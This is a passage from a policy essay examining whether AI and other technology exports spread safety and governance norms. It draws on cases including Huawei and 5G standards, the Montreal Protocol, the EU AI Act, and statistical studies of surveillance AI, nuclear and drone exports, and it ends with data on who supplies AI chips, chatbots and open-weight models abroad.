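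The effort paid off in the design of 5G. *Huawei Has Billions Riding on Claim to Be 5G Patents Powerhouse* (Morris, 2019) describes how Chinese companies pressed for polar codes, a method for correcting transmission errors, after 3GPP had already approved another method supported by American and other Western companies. 3GPP ended up using both, for different parts of the signal. By 2022 Huawei held more essential 5G patents than any other company, and Chinese companies together held about a third, according to *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

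Westerners were still a large majority of attendees at the meetings Baron and Kanevskaia studied, and Chinese participants made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees. At 3GPP, working for a European company appeared to improve a person's chances of becoming a chair.

Huawei's market share may have brought this influence or followed from it. By the late 2010s Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, and its sales paid for the research and the travel. But China already had an enormous home market when WAPI failed. By the time of 5G, it also had a company with useful inventions and people who knew how to get them accepted. Huawei's sales abroad grew over the same years, so the history cannot fully separate the two explanations. The influence has at least outlasted some of the sales. Several Western countries, including Australia, Britain and Sweden, barred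 Huawei from their 5G networks between 2018 and 2020, but IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* reports a 2026 ranking in which it was still among the leading patent holders. Patents last for about 20 years, however, so the effect of losing customers may take longer to appear.

Huawei earned royalties by getting an error-correction method into 5G, but its influence over the technical standard did not make Germany or Brazil adopt Chinese rules on surveillance.

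### When American companies held back

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send them technology. Explaining a design in a meeting can count as sending technology, and lawyers could not say with confidence which conversations with Huawei at standards meetings were legal. Huawei took part in more than 400 standards organisations, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove (2020).

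Standards organisations had no good way to respond to the American restrictions on Huawei. Lawfare's *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* explains that expelling the company would have removed a major contributor and encouraged it to build competing standards elsewhere. Some organisations tried making all their communications public, since the restrictions did not cover published information, but companies then hesitated to reveal their plans. 3GPP and the engineering association IEEE issued statements about complying with the American rules, then reversed or withdrew them after their members objected.

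Many American companies took part less in standards bodies. In April 2020, Nextgov's *Former National Security Council Officials Flag Backlash From Commerce Blacklisting Huawei* quoted the security chief of an Indiana hospital system, who sat in on IEEE committee calls and said the United States was no longer the dominant country. That is one person's impression, and the former officials in the article thought American participation had been falling for years. But the Commerce Department later accepted that uncertainty about the rules had caused American companies to limit their participation.

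The department responded in June 2020 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020). The rule let companies share low-level technology with Huawei and its affiliates, by then 114 of them, without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard. The bureau reasoned that American technological leadership required American companies to take part in standards organisations, where other members could fully consider their proposals.

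The exemption covered Huawei but not the many other Chinese organisations on the list, and it left out software and some encryption technology. In December 2021 the trade group USTelecom called a broader exemption the most important immediate step Washington could take to improve its leadership on standards, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021). In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to every organisation on the list and added software and certain encryption technology.

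American companies lost influence in these meetings because they stayed away, not because they had lost foreign customers. The US government tried to restore that influence by changing a rule that restricted conversations. A government that wants to shape AI standards could make the same mistake by restricting contact with Chinese AI companies too broadly.

### The Dubai conference

Unlike 3GPP, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, gives votes only to governments, one each. Western companies mostly prefer industry-led organisations. Baron and Kanevskaia note that Chinese companies favour the ITU, whose standards some African and Asian countries adopt as policy.

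In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the ITU's 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the new treaty to give governments a larger role in running the internet. The final text was milder than their proposals and stated that it did not cover the content of communications. But it included articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, which the United States feared could justify censorship. The conference also attached a non-binding resolution about the internet. The United States refused to sign. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign at the conference, 89 did.

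American companies dominated internet services in most of the world outside China at the time. If customers tended to follow their supplier on governance, many more countries should have sided with the United States. Brazil and Mexico signed, although their citizens relied heavily on Google and Facebook, and so did South Korea, an American ally. India and Kenya did not sign. Most of the other countries that did not sign were European or close American partners, which suggests that political outlook mattered more than who supplied the technology. The count is a rough measure, because some delegations delayed signing only to consult their governments.

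Later events fit the supplier's view better. The revised treaty took effect in 2015 for the countries that had accepted it, but the internet worked much as before. Private companies and technical groups, many of them American, continued to run its services and write its protocols. Although American market power did not win the vote, it probably helped reduce the vote's importance.

That kind of power is more useful for blocking a rule than for spreading one. The United States could ignore a treaty it disliked because the internet already worked the way it preferred. For a new AI safety norm, leaving things as they are would usually mean having no norm.

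### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest example of a safety rule that spread through trade. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The limits protect every country, including those that don't adopt them, so each country had a reason to let others bear the cost. A company could also have moved its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty and exported from there.

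The treaty deals with these problems in several steps:

1. Members limit their own production and consumption. The original text required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.
2. Members stop trading with outsiders. From 1990 they could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They then extended the import ban to products that contain CFCs, such as fridges and air conditioners. A country that had not joined could escape the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits.
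3. Poorer countries get more time. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year could delay the cuts by ten years.
4. Richer countries pay the extra costs. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund that covers what developing countries spend on switching, such as new equipment for a fridge factory.

The trade limits made joining more attractive as membership grew, because outsiders had fewer countries to trade CFCs with, and hardly any once most large economies belonged. The treaty could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the trade limits covered a large market from the start. This is an example of the market-access model described earlier, which does not depend on who supplies the outsider.

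South Korea, a large exporter of cars, appliances and electronics, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, and historians often cite it as a country that the treaty's trade limits persuaded to join. China and India had refused to join without financial help. The treaty's fund for developing countries began with $160 million for three years and was to grow to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009, and its members have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

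The development of CFC substitutes supports the argument for foreign deployment. Nobody would have given up refrigeration to protect the ozone layer, so the treaty depended on affordable chemicals that did the same job. The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of the market, and was well placed to develop them. In 1986 American producers dropped their opposition to international limits, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It then sold substitutes around the world. If no company had been able to supply them, the trade limits might have kept poor countries out of the treaty instead of bringing them in.

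Some accounts say that DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol in order to sell its new products. This is only partly convincing, because DuPont did not yet have commercial substitutes for many uses of CFCs when countries signed the treaty in 1987. DuPont also had a defensive motive, since Congress and American regulators seemed likely to limit CFCs anyway and an international rule would bind its European competitors too.

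European and Japanese chemical companies also developed substitutes. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards with water-based methods, or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning, and shared these techniques with factories in developing countries. In 1993 the East German manufacturer Foron, working with Greenpeace, began selling fridges cooled by ordinary hydrocarbons. Greenpeace left the technology free for anyone to use, and manufacturers in China and elsewhere adopted it. The treaty depended on someone supplying safe products abroad, but that did not require the United States to win the market.

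The AI equivalent of a substitute would be a model that is almost as useful as a dangerous one, costs about as much, and has reliable safeguards. American companies might supply it, but so might a Chinese company that releases its model's weights.

Two other differences make the precedent harder to follow. The US government estimated that the treaty's cuts would bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country took part. The United States could therefore lead without fearing it would regret it. Governments have no comparable agreed estimate for slowing or testing frontier AI, and many expect a country that acts alone to lose out.

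Inspectors can test a fridge for CFCs, but a test can't show that a circuit board was made with CFCs if none remain in it. The Montreal Protocol required its members to consider banning such goods, and in 1993 they decided that a ban was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European Union rules spread without a treaty or a threat. In what she calls the de facto effect, a company that must follow a strict European rule may find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt the rule as law. A company that has already paid to comply may ask its own government to impose the rule on its competitors, or governments may copy the law for other reasons.

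In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The market must be large enough that companies will not give it up. The regulator must have the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too. They must apply to something that cannot easily move to another country, such as consumers, rather than investors' money. Finally, treating markets differently must be costly or impractical for the company.

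None of these conditions requires Europe to make the product. Its influence comes from having about 450 million fairly rich customers.

Data protection is Bradford's best-known example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It gives those people several rights, including the right to see and delete the data a company holds about them. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere.

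Facebook instead changed its terms before the GDPR took effect. About 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the law. Facebook could separate its markets, so Bradford's last condition did not hold.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has also influenced legislation abroad. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018. Japan added protections for European data, and in 2019 the European Commission agreed to let personal data flow there freely. This kind of arrangement is itself a market-access rule, because weak privacy laws make it harder for a country's companies to do business with Europe. By early 2023, the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with data privacy laws. Many of these laws followed European rules from the 1990s, and some governments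 barely enforce theirs. Even so, European ideas about privacy spread while American companies supplied most of the world's online services and the United States had no comparable federal law.

### The EU AI Act abroad

The EU tried to repeat this success with its AI Act, which became law in August 2024. The act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that these extra duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

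Two years earlier, while the act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of it would spread through both companies and foreign laws. They thought the effect on companies was especially likely for large American technology firms that sold high-risk systems.

Some foreign laws resemble the European one. South Korea's general AI law, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. It also requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill that would ban some uses of AI and regulate high-risk ones, and sent it to the lower house.

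These countries adopted the EU's idea of regulating by risk more readily than its strictness. South Korea's law has no list of banned uses, and its largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large company. Japan took a different approach in May 2025, with a law that promotes AI and contains no fines. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when its parliament was suspended. The de jure part of the forecast therefore looks partly right so far. Similar wording does not prove that one country copied another. But none of the three countries with similar laws or bills depends on European AI, so European exports are unlikely to explain the similarity.

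The effect on companies may be stronger for frontier models, because training and testing are hard to divide by market. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world. If it must test whether that model can help people make biological weapons before selling it in France, users in Kenya also benefit from any fixes. Product features are much easier to vary by market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold new models that handle images from Europe because of regulatory uncertainty, and Apple delayed several AI features there.

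In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how developers can meet their duties under the act. Makers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to set out in advance which risks they would not accept, and to test for dangers such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

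The code brought most of the leading American companies under a European safety rule, even though no European company was leading at the frontier. How much it changed their behaviour is uncertain, because several of them had already published similar policies and made similar promises in Seoul in 2024. A legal duty may matter most later, if a company wants to abandon a promise that has become burdensome.

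The code came out two months late, and European standards bodies missed their deadlines for writing the technical standards that companies needed to know how to meet the high-risk requirements. The EU had tightened its control over such bodies in 2022, when it gave national organisations the exclusive power to adopt and revise European standards. It believed the existing process favoured foreign multinationals, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2023), which warned that the EU could damage a system that served it well.

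In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. That November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Most would start by December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices would start by August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The postponement would also delay any test of the effect that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely.

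The delays are some evidence that a rule-maker needs its own AI industry, though for a different reason than advocates of exports usually give. Foreign companies still want to sell in Europe, but European leaders worry that strict rules will keep their own companies behind, which makes the rules harder to defend at home. A leading industry would not necessarily help. American AI companies have lobbied against many rules in the United States, and European companies would have more to protect if they were ahead.

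The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

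These powers work best on companies that earn a lot of money in Europe. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights and has no European office or revenue has little to lose, and Europeans could still download the model from elsewhere after an order to withdraw it. The act also may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research and never puts on the market, however dangerous the model is.

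The lack of strong European models also limits the Commission's bargaining power. If it withdrew a leading American model from the market, European businesses would have to switch to another American model, a Chinese one or a weaker European one. A fine would not cause that disruption, so it is a more believable threat. Europe can set conditions for selling a model to its citizens, but it cannot make a foreign company or government supply one. Washington can also interrupt the supply, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

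## Statistical studies of whether norms travel with trade

The histories of nuclear, drone and telecommunications exports each cover only a few countries, and a single war or alliance can explain what any one of those countries did. Statistical studies compare dozens of countries, so they can test whether buyers generally adopt their supplier's practices. Researchers have run such studies on surveillance AI, telecommunications equipment, nuclear power, armed drones, labour law and environmental management, but not yet on AI safety.

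### The selection problem

Nearly every study of trade and norms has a problem that statisticians call selection, because governments may choose suppliers that suit what they already want. Suppose a government that wants to track protesters buys cameras from a Chinese company, and a government that wants to manage traffic buys them from an American one. If the first country is more repressive five years later, the Chinese company may have had little to do with it.

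The gap between the two groups of buyers has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the supplier + gap that would have existed anyway

If repression rises by 10 points in countries that buy Chinese cameras and by 2 points in those that buy American ones, the gap is 8 points. But if repression would have risen 6 points more in the first group whatever it bought, the supplier's effect is only 2 points. Researchers can't observe those 6 points directly, so they estimate them by comparing buyers of similar wealth, following the same country before and after a purchase, or checking whether unrelated products show the same pattern.

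### Who buys surveillance AI

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and similar technology from 2008 to 2021. They started with a Carnegie Endowment list of sources on government purchases, then searched company websites and news reports for more. Their main analysis covers the 100 largest economies, where Chinese companies made 238 deals in 83 countries and American companies made 211 deals in 57.

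China is a large exporter of many products, so raw counts of its surveillance AI exports could mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each country's exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, accounting for the size of the exporting and importing economies and the distance between them. China's advantage over other exporters in the chance of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other products.

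They then separated the mature democracies among the buyers from the autocracies and weak democracies. Compared with China's other advanced exports, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For American exports, the corresponding difference was about −1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

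Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical departure from the average), the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because its margin of error extends to about zero. But the researchers found no such pattern for American surveillance AI, for China's other advanced exports, or for mature democracies.

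Which governments buy surveillance AI is itself a finding of this research. Those facing protests looked for tools of control and often bought them from China. It is less clear whether the tools then changed the governments. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. The decline was about as large when the technology was American, although that estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the worse elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. If so, buying from American companies did little to spread American norms of restraint.

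The data come from public announcements, and American companies may be reluctant to announce sales to dictatorships. When the researchers removed the United States from their comparison of China with other exporters, they got very similar results. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had also restricted such sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018, but China's bias towards autocracies also appears in earlier deals, though less strongly. The researchers know the value of only about 5% of the contracts, which remains a weakness because a few cameras at a bridge can count as much as a national police system.

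### Huawei contracts and digital repression

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter tested more directly whether Chinese technology changes the countries that buy it. They used records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* describes their method, generalised synthetic control, which predicts how much repression a buyer would have had without the contract. The prediction uses data from countries that did not buy and is fitted to the buyer's own earlier record. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted repression.

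After the contracts, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring in autocracies each increased by roughly 20 to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. In democracies, the effects were inconsistent and at most about 3% of the gap.

Carter and Carter found no similar effect from the general growth of internet and telephone networks, so something about Huawei's equipment or support may matter. Direct help from Huawei's staff is one possible explanation. Beraja and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is right, a supplier's staff can pass on surveillance methods along with the equipment.

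Selection looks less severe here than in the trade in facial recognition. Huawei's contracts went mainly to populous, poorer countries that already received Chinese aid, and once the researchers accounted for population, income and aid, autocracies were no more likely to get them. That is plausible, because most of the money paid for communications equipment that any country might want. CDDRL notes, however, that in the raw figures only one of the top 20 recipients, Costa Rica, is rated "Free" by Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political rights.

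The method matches countries on their past, but it still can't account for a ruler's plans. If a president orders Huawei equipment as part of a planned crackdown on critics, the estimate of the equipment's effect will include some repression that the president would have carried out anyway. The measures of repression also rely on expert judgement, and governments keep many of the contracts secret.

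An earlier version of the research, Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, covered only Africa, where autocracies received 81% of Huawei's transfers. There too, the effect depended on a country's existing political institutions.

*Connect First, then Suppress* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined foreign aid for communications projects in developing countries and found that Chinese aid was associated with less internet freedom, particularly in autocracies. Aid from the United States and the World Bank showed no similar decline. This is a correlation, and a government that already intends to censor the internet may prefer a Chinese project. If American norms travelled with American equipment, internet freedom should have improved, but the absence of a decline doesn't show that it did.

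These studies give more support to the fear that Chinese technology strengthens repression than to the hope that American technology would spread better rules. They also suggest that the buying country's institutions matter a great deal, since the same Huawei equipment seems to have had little effect where courts, newspapers and elections could restrain the government.

### Nuclear assistance

Nuclear exports offer a longer record and a sharper disagreement, over whether supplying a technology spreads restraint or just the ability to misuse it.

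In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues that assistance creates a body of experts and a bureaucracy with an interest in nuclear technology, which makes a bomb easier to build and more tempting.

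Four researchers responded in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010). In his book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig linked the spread of weapons to a much narrower set of transfers, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. On that view, the main danger comes from a few kinds of sale that suppliers could refuse while still exporting ordinary reactors.

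Fuhrmann's other work raises a selection problem. His doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. Some of the link between assistance and weapons could therefore exist because states that already want a bomb seek assistance. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) concluded that suppliers chose their partners mostly for strategic reasons and that concern about proliferation had very little influence.

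That conclusion fits poorly with the claim that suppliers used exports to draw countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both could be partly true, because Fuhrmann's data combine the years before India's 1974 nuclear test, when export rules were looser, with the stricter years after it.

Nicholas Miller (2017) reached a different conclusion about the risk in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He objected to counting agreements because more than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. He counted reactors instead, using a dataset that runs from 1954 to 2000.

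In countries with a working power reactor, the chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year was 0.17%, compared with 0.25% in countries without one. Counting countries with reactors under construction as reactor countries reverses the comparison, to 0.51% against 0.20%. But countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which also makes them more able to build a bomb. After Miller accounted for wealth and industry, having a reactor in operation or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40%, but this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

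Countries that tried to build a nuclear bomb also succeeded at similar rates whether they had a nuclear energy programme (four of nine) or not (three of eight). But this result depends on how North Korea is classified. It briefly had power reactors under construction, and counting it among the countries with a programme changes the rates to 50% and about 29%.

All of Miller's annual percentages rest on roughly 15 weapons programmes, only one of which began in a country with a working power reactor. With so few cases, his analysis could easily miss a real effect, as he acknowledges. His measure also leaves out research reactors, including the kind that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The two researchers may therefore disagree less than it seems. Nuclear assistance in general could spread dangerous knowledge even if power reactors, the most closely watched form of assistance,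 add little risk of their own.

Miller's explanation for his result supports the case for conditional exports. He argues that a power reactor attracts inspectors and spies, which makes a weapons programme harder to hide. It also gives the country something to lose, because most reactors need fuel and parts from abroad. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did all five of the main countries supplying reactors.

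A 1974 American government study had similarly argued that a "vigorous" programme of commercial nuclear cooperation would help maintain American influence over foreign programmes. Miller agrees that dependence can restrain buyers, but he notes that the United States kept a pivotal role in setting the group's rules after its market position had eroded. He also cites two studies that found rivalry among nuclear suppliers could set off a race to the bottom in export standards, so competition may even have worked against restraint.

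### Armed drones

*Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) analysed which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. It found no clear difference between democracies and other countries up to 2010. From 2011, when China entered the export market, non-democracies became significantly more likely to get armed drones.

This fits the history of drone exports, in which China sold to countries that Washington had refused. Selection therefore works differently here, because sellers were also choosing their buyers. Comparing the periods before and after 2011 also captures the effects of everything else that changed around then. Drones became cheaper and more familiar, and the wars that broke out in Libya, Syria and Yemen gave several Middle Eastern governments new reasons to want them.

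Horowitz and his colleagues measured who obtained armed drones, not how the buyers used them, so their results bear only on the American rule about who may own them. Selling more American drones would not have restored that rule, because the sales would have gone to the countries it was meant to exclude.

### Labour and environmental standards

All the research so far examines whether customers become more like their suppliers. Studies of labour and environmental standards have found influence in the opposite direction, from customers to the countries that sell to them.

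Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. For each one, they calculated the average strength of labour rights in the countries that bought its exports, weighted by the share of exports each bought. Developing countries tended to have stronger labour laws when the countries that bought their exports legally protected workers' rights to organise and bargain.

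The effect on how employers treated workers in practice was weaker. A government can pass a law to please its customers and then fail to enforce it, and the same could happen with AI rules.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied companies' adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, in 108 countries over seven years. A certified company must set goals, keep records and pass outside audits, but the standard doesn't limit how much it may pollute. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, is similar in this way. They found that exporting encouraged companies to adopt ISO 14001 if the main export markets had adopted it widely. Exporting to places that had not adopted it did not have the same effect.

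Selection could explain part of both results. Importers in strict countries may look for suppliers that already behave well, and some rich countries offer lower tariffs to poorer ones that protect workers. These tariff offers do influence the poorer countries, but through a deliberate bargain rather than trade alone. Countries that trade heavily with each other also tend to be neighbours with similar politics and laws.

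Even with these doubts, the results count against the view that the United States must supply the world with AI to set the world's rules for it. They suggest that an American developer with many European customers would adopt European expectations, which is also how the Brussels effect works. Customers who care mostly about price and dislike restrictions would instead push the developer toward fewer restrictions.

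However, investment may work differently from ordinary trade. *Investing Up* (2007), by Prakash and Potoski, found that foreign direct investment was associated with wider adoption of ISO 14001 when it came from countries where the standard was already common. Here the norm did travel from the company's home country to the host country, perhaps because companies like to run all their sites the same way.

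That gives some support to Lu and Winter-Levy's emphasis on American cloud services. A data centre that Microsoft owns and runs in Indonesia is more like a foreign-owned factory than a shipment of chips, and Microsoft would probably bring its security practices with it. But Microsoft would be applying those practices to its own building. Local companies might copy them, or Indonesia might write them into law, but neither would happen automatically.

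### From these studies to AI safety

Capabilities seem to spread through trade more readily than norms do. Facial recognition, nuclear expertise and armed drones all reached governments that wanted them, and what those governments did next depended heavily on their own politics. The better evidence that a supplier can change a buyer's behaviour comes from Huawei's contracts in autocracies, where the technology helped rulers do something they probably wanted to do already. Following a safety rule burdens the buyer, so such rules should be harder to spread through trade. The most encouraging case for conditional exports is reactors that depend on suppliers for fuel, but those suppliers had largely agreed on their terms.

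None of the researchers measured AI safety norms. The closest work, on surveillance AI, covers a kind of software that police could use long before today's general-purpose models existed, and its data end in 2021. The outcomes it measures are purchases, unrest and the quality of elections. A government could do well or badly on these whether or not it has strict rules on testing models for dangerous abilities.

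Norms for frontier developers apply to so few companies that no statistical method can separate the effect of foreign sales from the other differences between companies. Rules on the use of AI are better suited to statistical study, because each country could adopt them at a different time. A researcher could record when each government began to require safety tests or incident reports, and whose chips, cloud services and models the country was using beforehand.

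SAIS-CARI (2021), a China-Africa research programme at Johns Hopkins University, used a related design to study internet governance. Its researchers compared Chinese lending for technology projects in Africa with a 2020 statement in which a group of African countries supported proposals that Chinese companies had made at the International Telecommunication Union. Support for a rule is closer to the AI debate than measures of repression are. But governments that already favour state control of the internet might both borrow from China and sign the statement, and signing required little of any government.

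To avoid selection bias, researchers need countries to change supplier for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Export controls sometimes force such a change. The American order of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models regardless of what their governments wanted. But it applied to every foreign country, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, and it ended within weeks, before any government could have rewritten its laws. A longer restriction that covered some countries but not similar ones would be a much better test.

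## Measurements of whose AI is used abroad and how safe it is

Measurements only partly support two assumptions behind the argument for competing abroad: that countries choose between American and Chinese AI, and that their choice changes how safe their AI is. Countries often run Chinese models on American chips, and some American models do worse than Chinese ones on safety tests.

### Chips and cloud services

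American companies are furthest ahead in chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026). China still can't make enough AI chips for its own companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world cloud market, although that figure includes ordinary computing, such as website hosting, as well as AI.

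These figures don't show who uses the chips. A count of American chips in Southeast Asia would have included the ones Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly used to train their models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap in export law that allowed this training.

Most countries have few AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing power) in only 39 countries. Thirty of those countries offered GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Together, the United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. The count leaves out private data centres and shows where the chips are, not who owns them. Still, it suggests that many governments can in practice choose only whose computing power to rent.

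### Chatbots

Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first three months of 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore and 48.6% in Norway. It was 10.1% in Nigeria and 8.7% in Kenya, according to iAfrica. If the estimate is right, more than nine in ten working-age Kenyans used neither American nor Chinese AI, so competition there is mostly over future users.

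Microsoft bases its estimate on data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The estimate is probably less reliable where most people go online by phone and few use Microsoft software. It also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses AI all day, and it doesn't show whose AI they used.

Microsoft estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and roughly 43% in Russia, according to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in any of these countries, so these shares are weak evidence of what people choose when they can easily get both American and Chinese chatbots.

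### Open-weight downloads

Lambert and Brand (2026) compared the use of about 1,500 leading open-weight models, measured by downloads, how often developers built new models from them, and how much they ran on commercial services. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

Most of the download figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Hugging Face also reports that about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. These three shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't all describe the same set of downloads. The national shares probably exclude many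 models that Hugging Face could not assign to a country.

Counts of derivatives, the new models that developers make by adapting existing ones, are also uncertain. Munga cites Hugging Face research that found more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. Qwen is ahead on either count, but American open models are also popular. From January to mid-August 2026, Google's were downloaded 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times.

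Download counts are a poor measure of use. A software company's automated tests might download the same model thousands of times, while a ministry might download it once and use it to answer questions from a million citizens. Many people download models and never run them. Once a bank has copied Qwen onto its own servers, nothing it does with the model appears in Hugging Face's figures.

Most downloads are also of models far less capable than those at the frontier. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads to date, and that no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Such small models typically do jobs like searching or sorting text. A country could download millions of them without using any that a rule on dangerous capabilities would cover.

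### Chinese models on American chips

Bresnick and two co-authors point out that at least 16 companies based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. One of them is Amazon, through its Bedrock service. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks also run Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes resources to help customers do so. Chinese developers can earn money from this. Moonshot, for example, requires companies that offer its Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

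The article treats this as a problem for Washington because American success in chips and data centres is helping Chinese models spread. It also weakens the lock-in argument, since countries that buy American chips can still use models from elsewhere.

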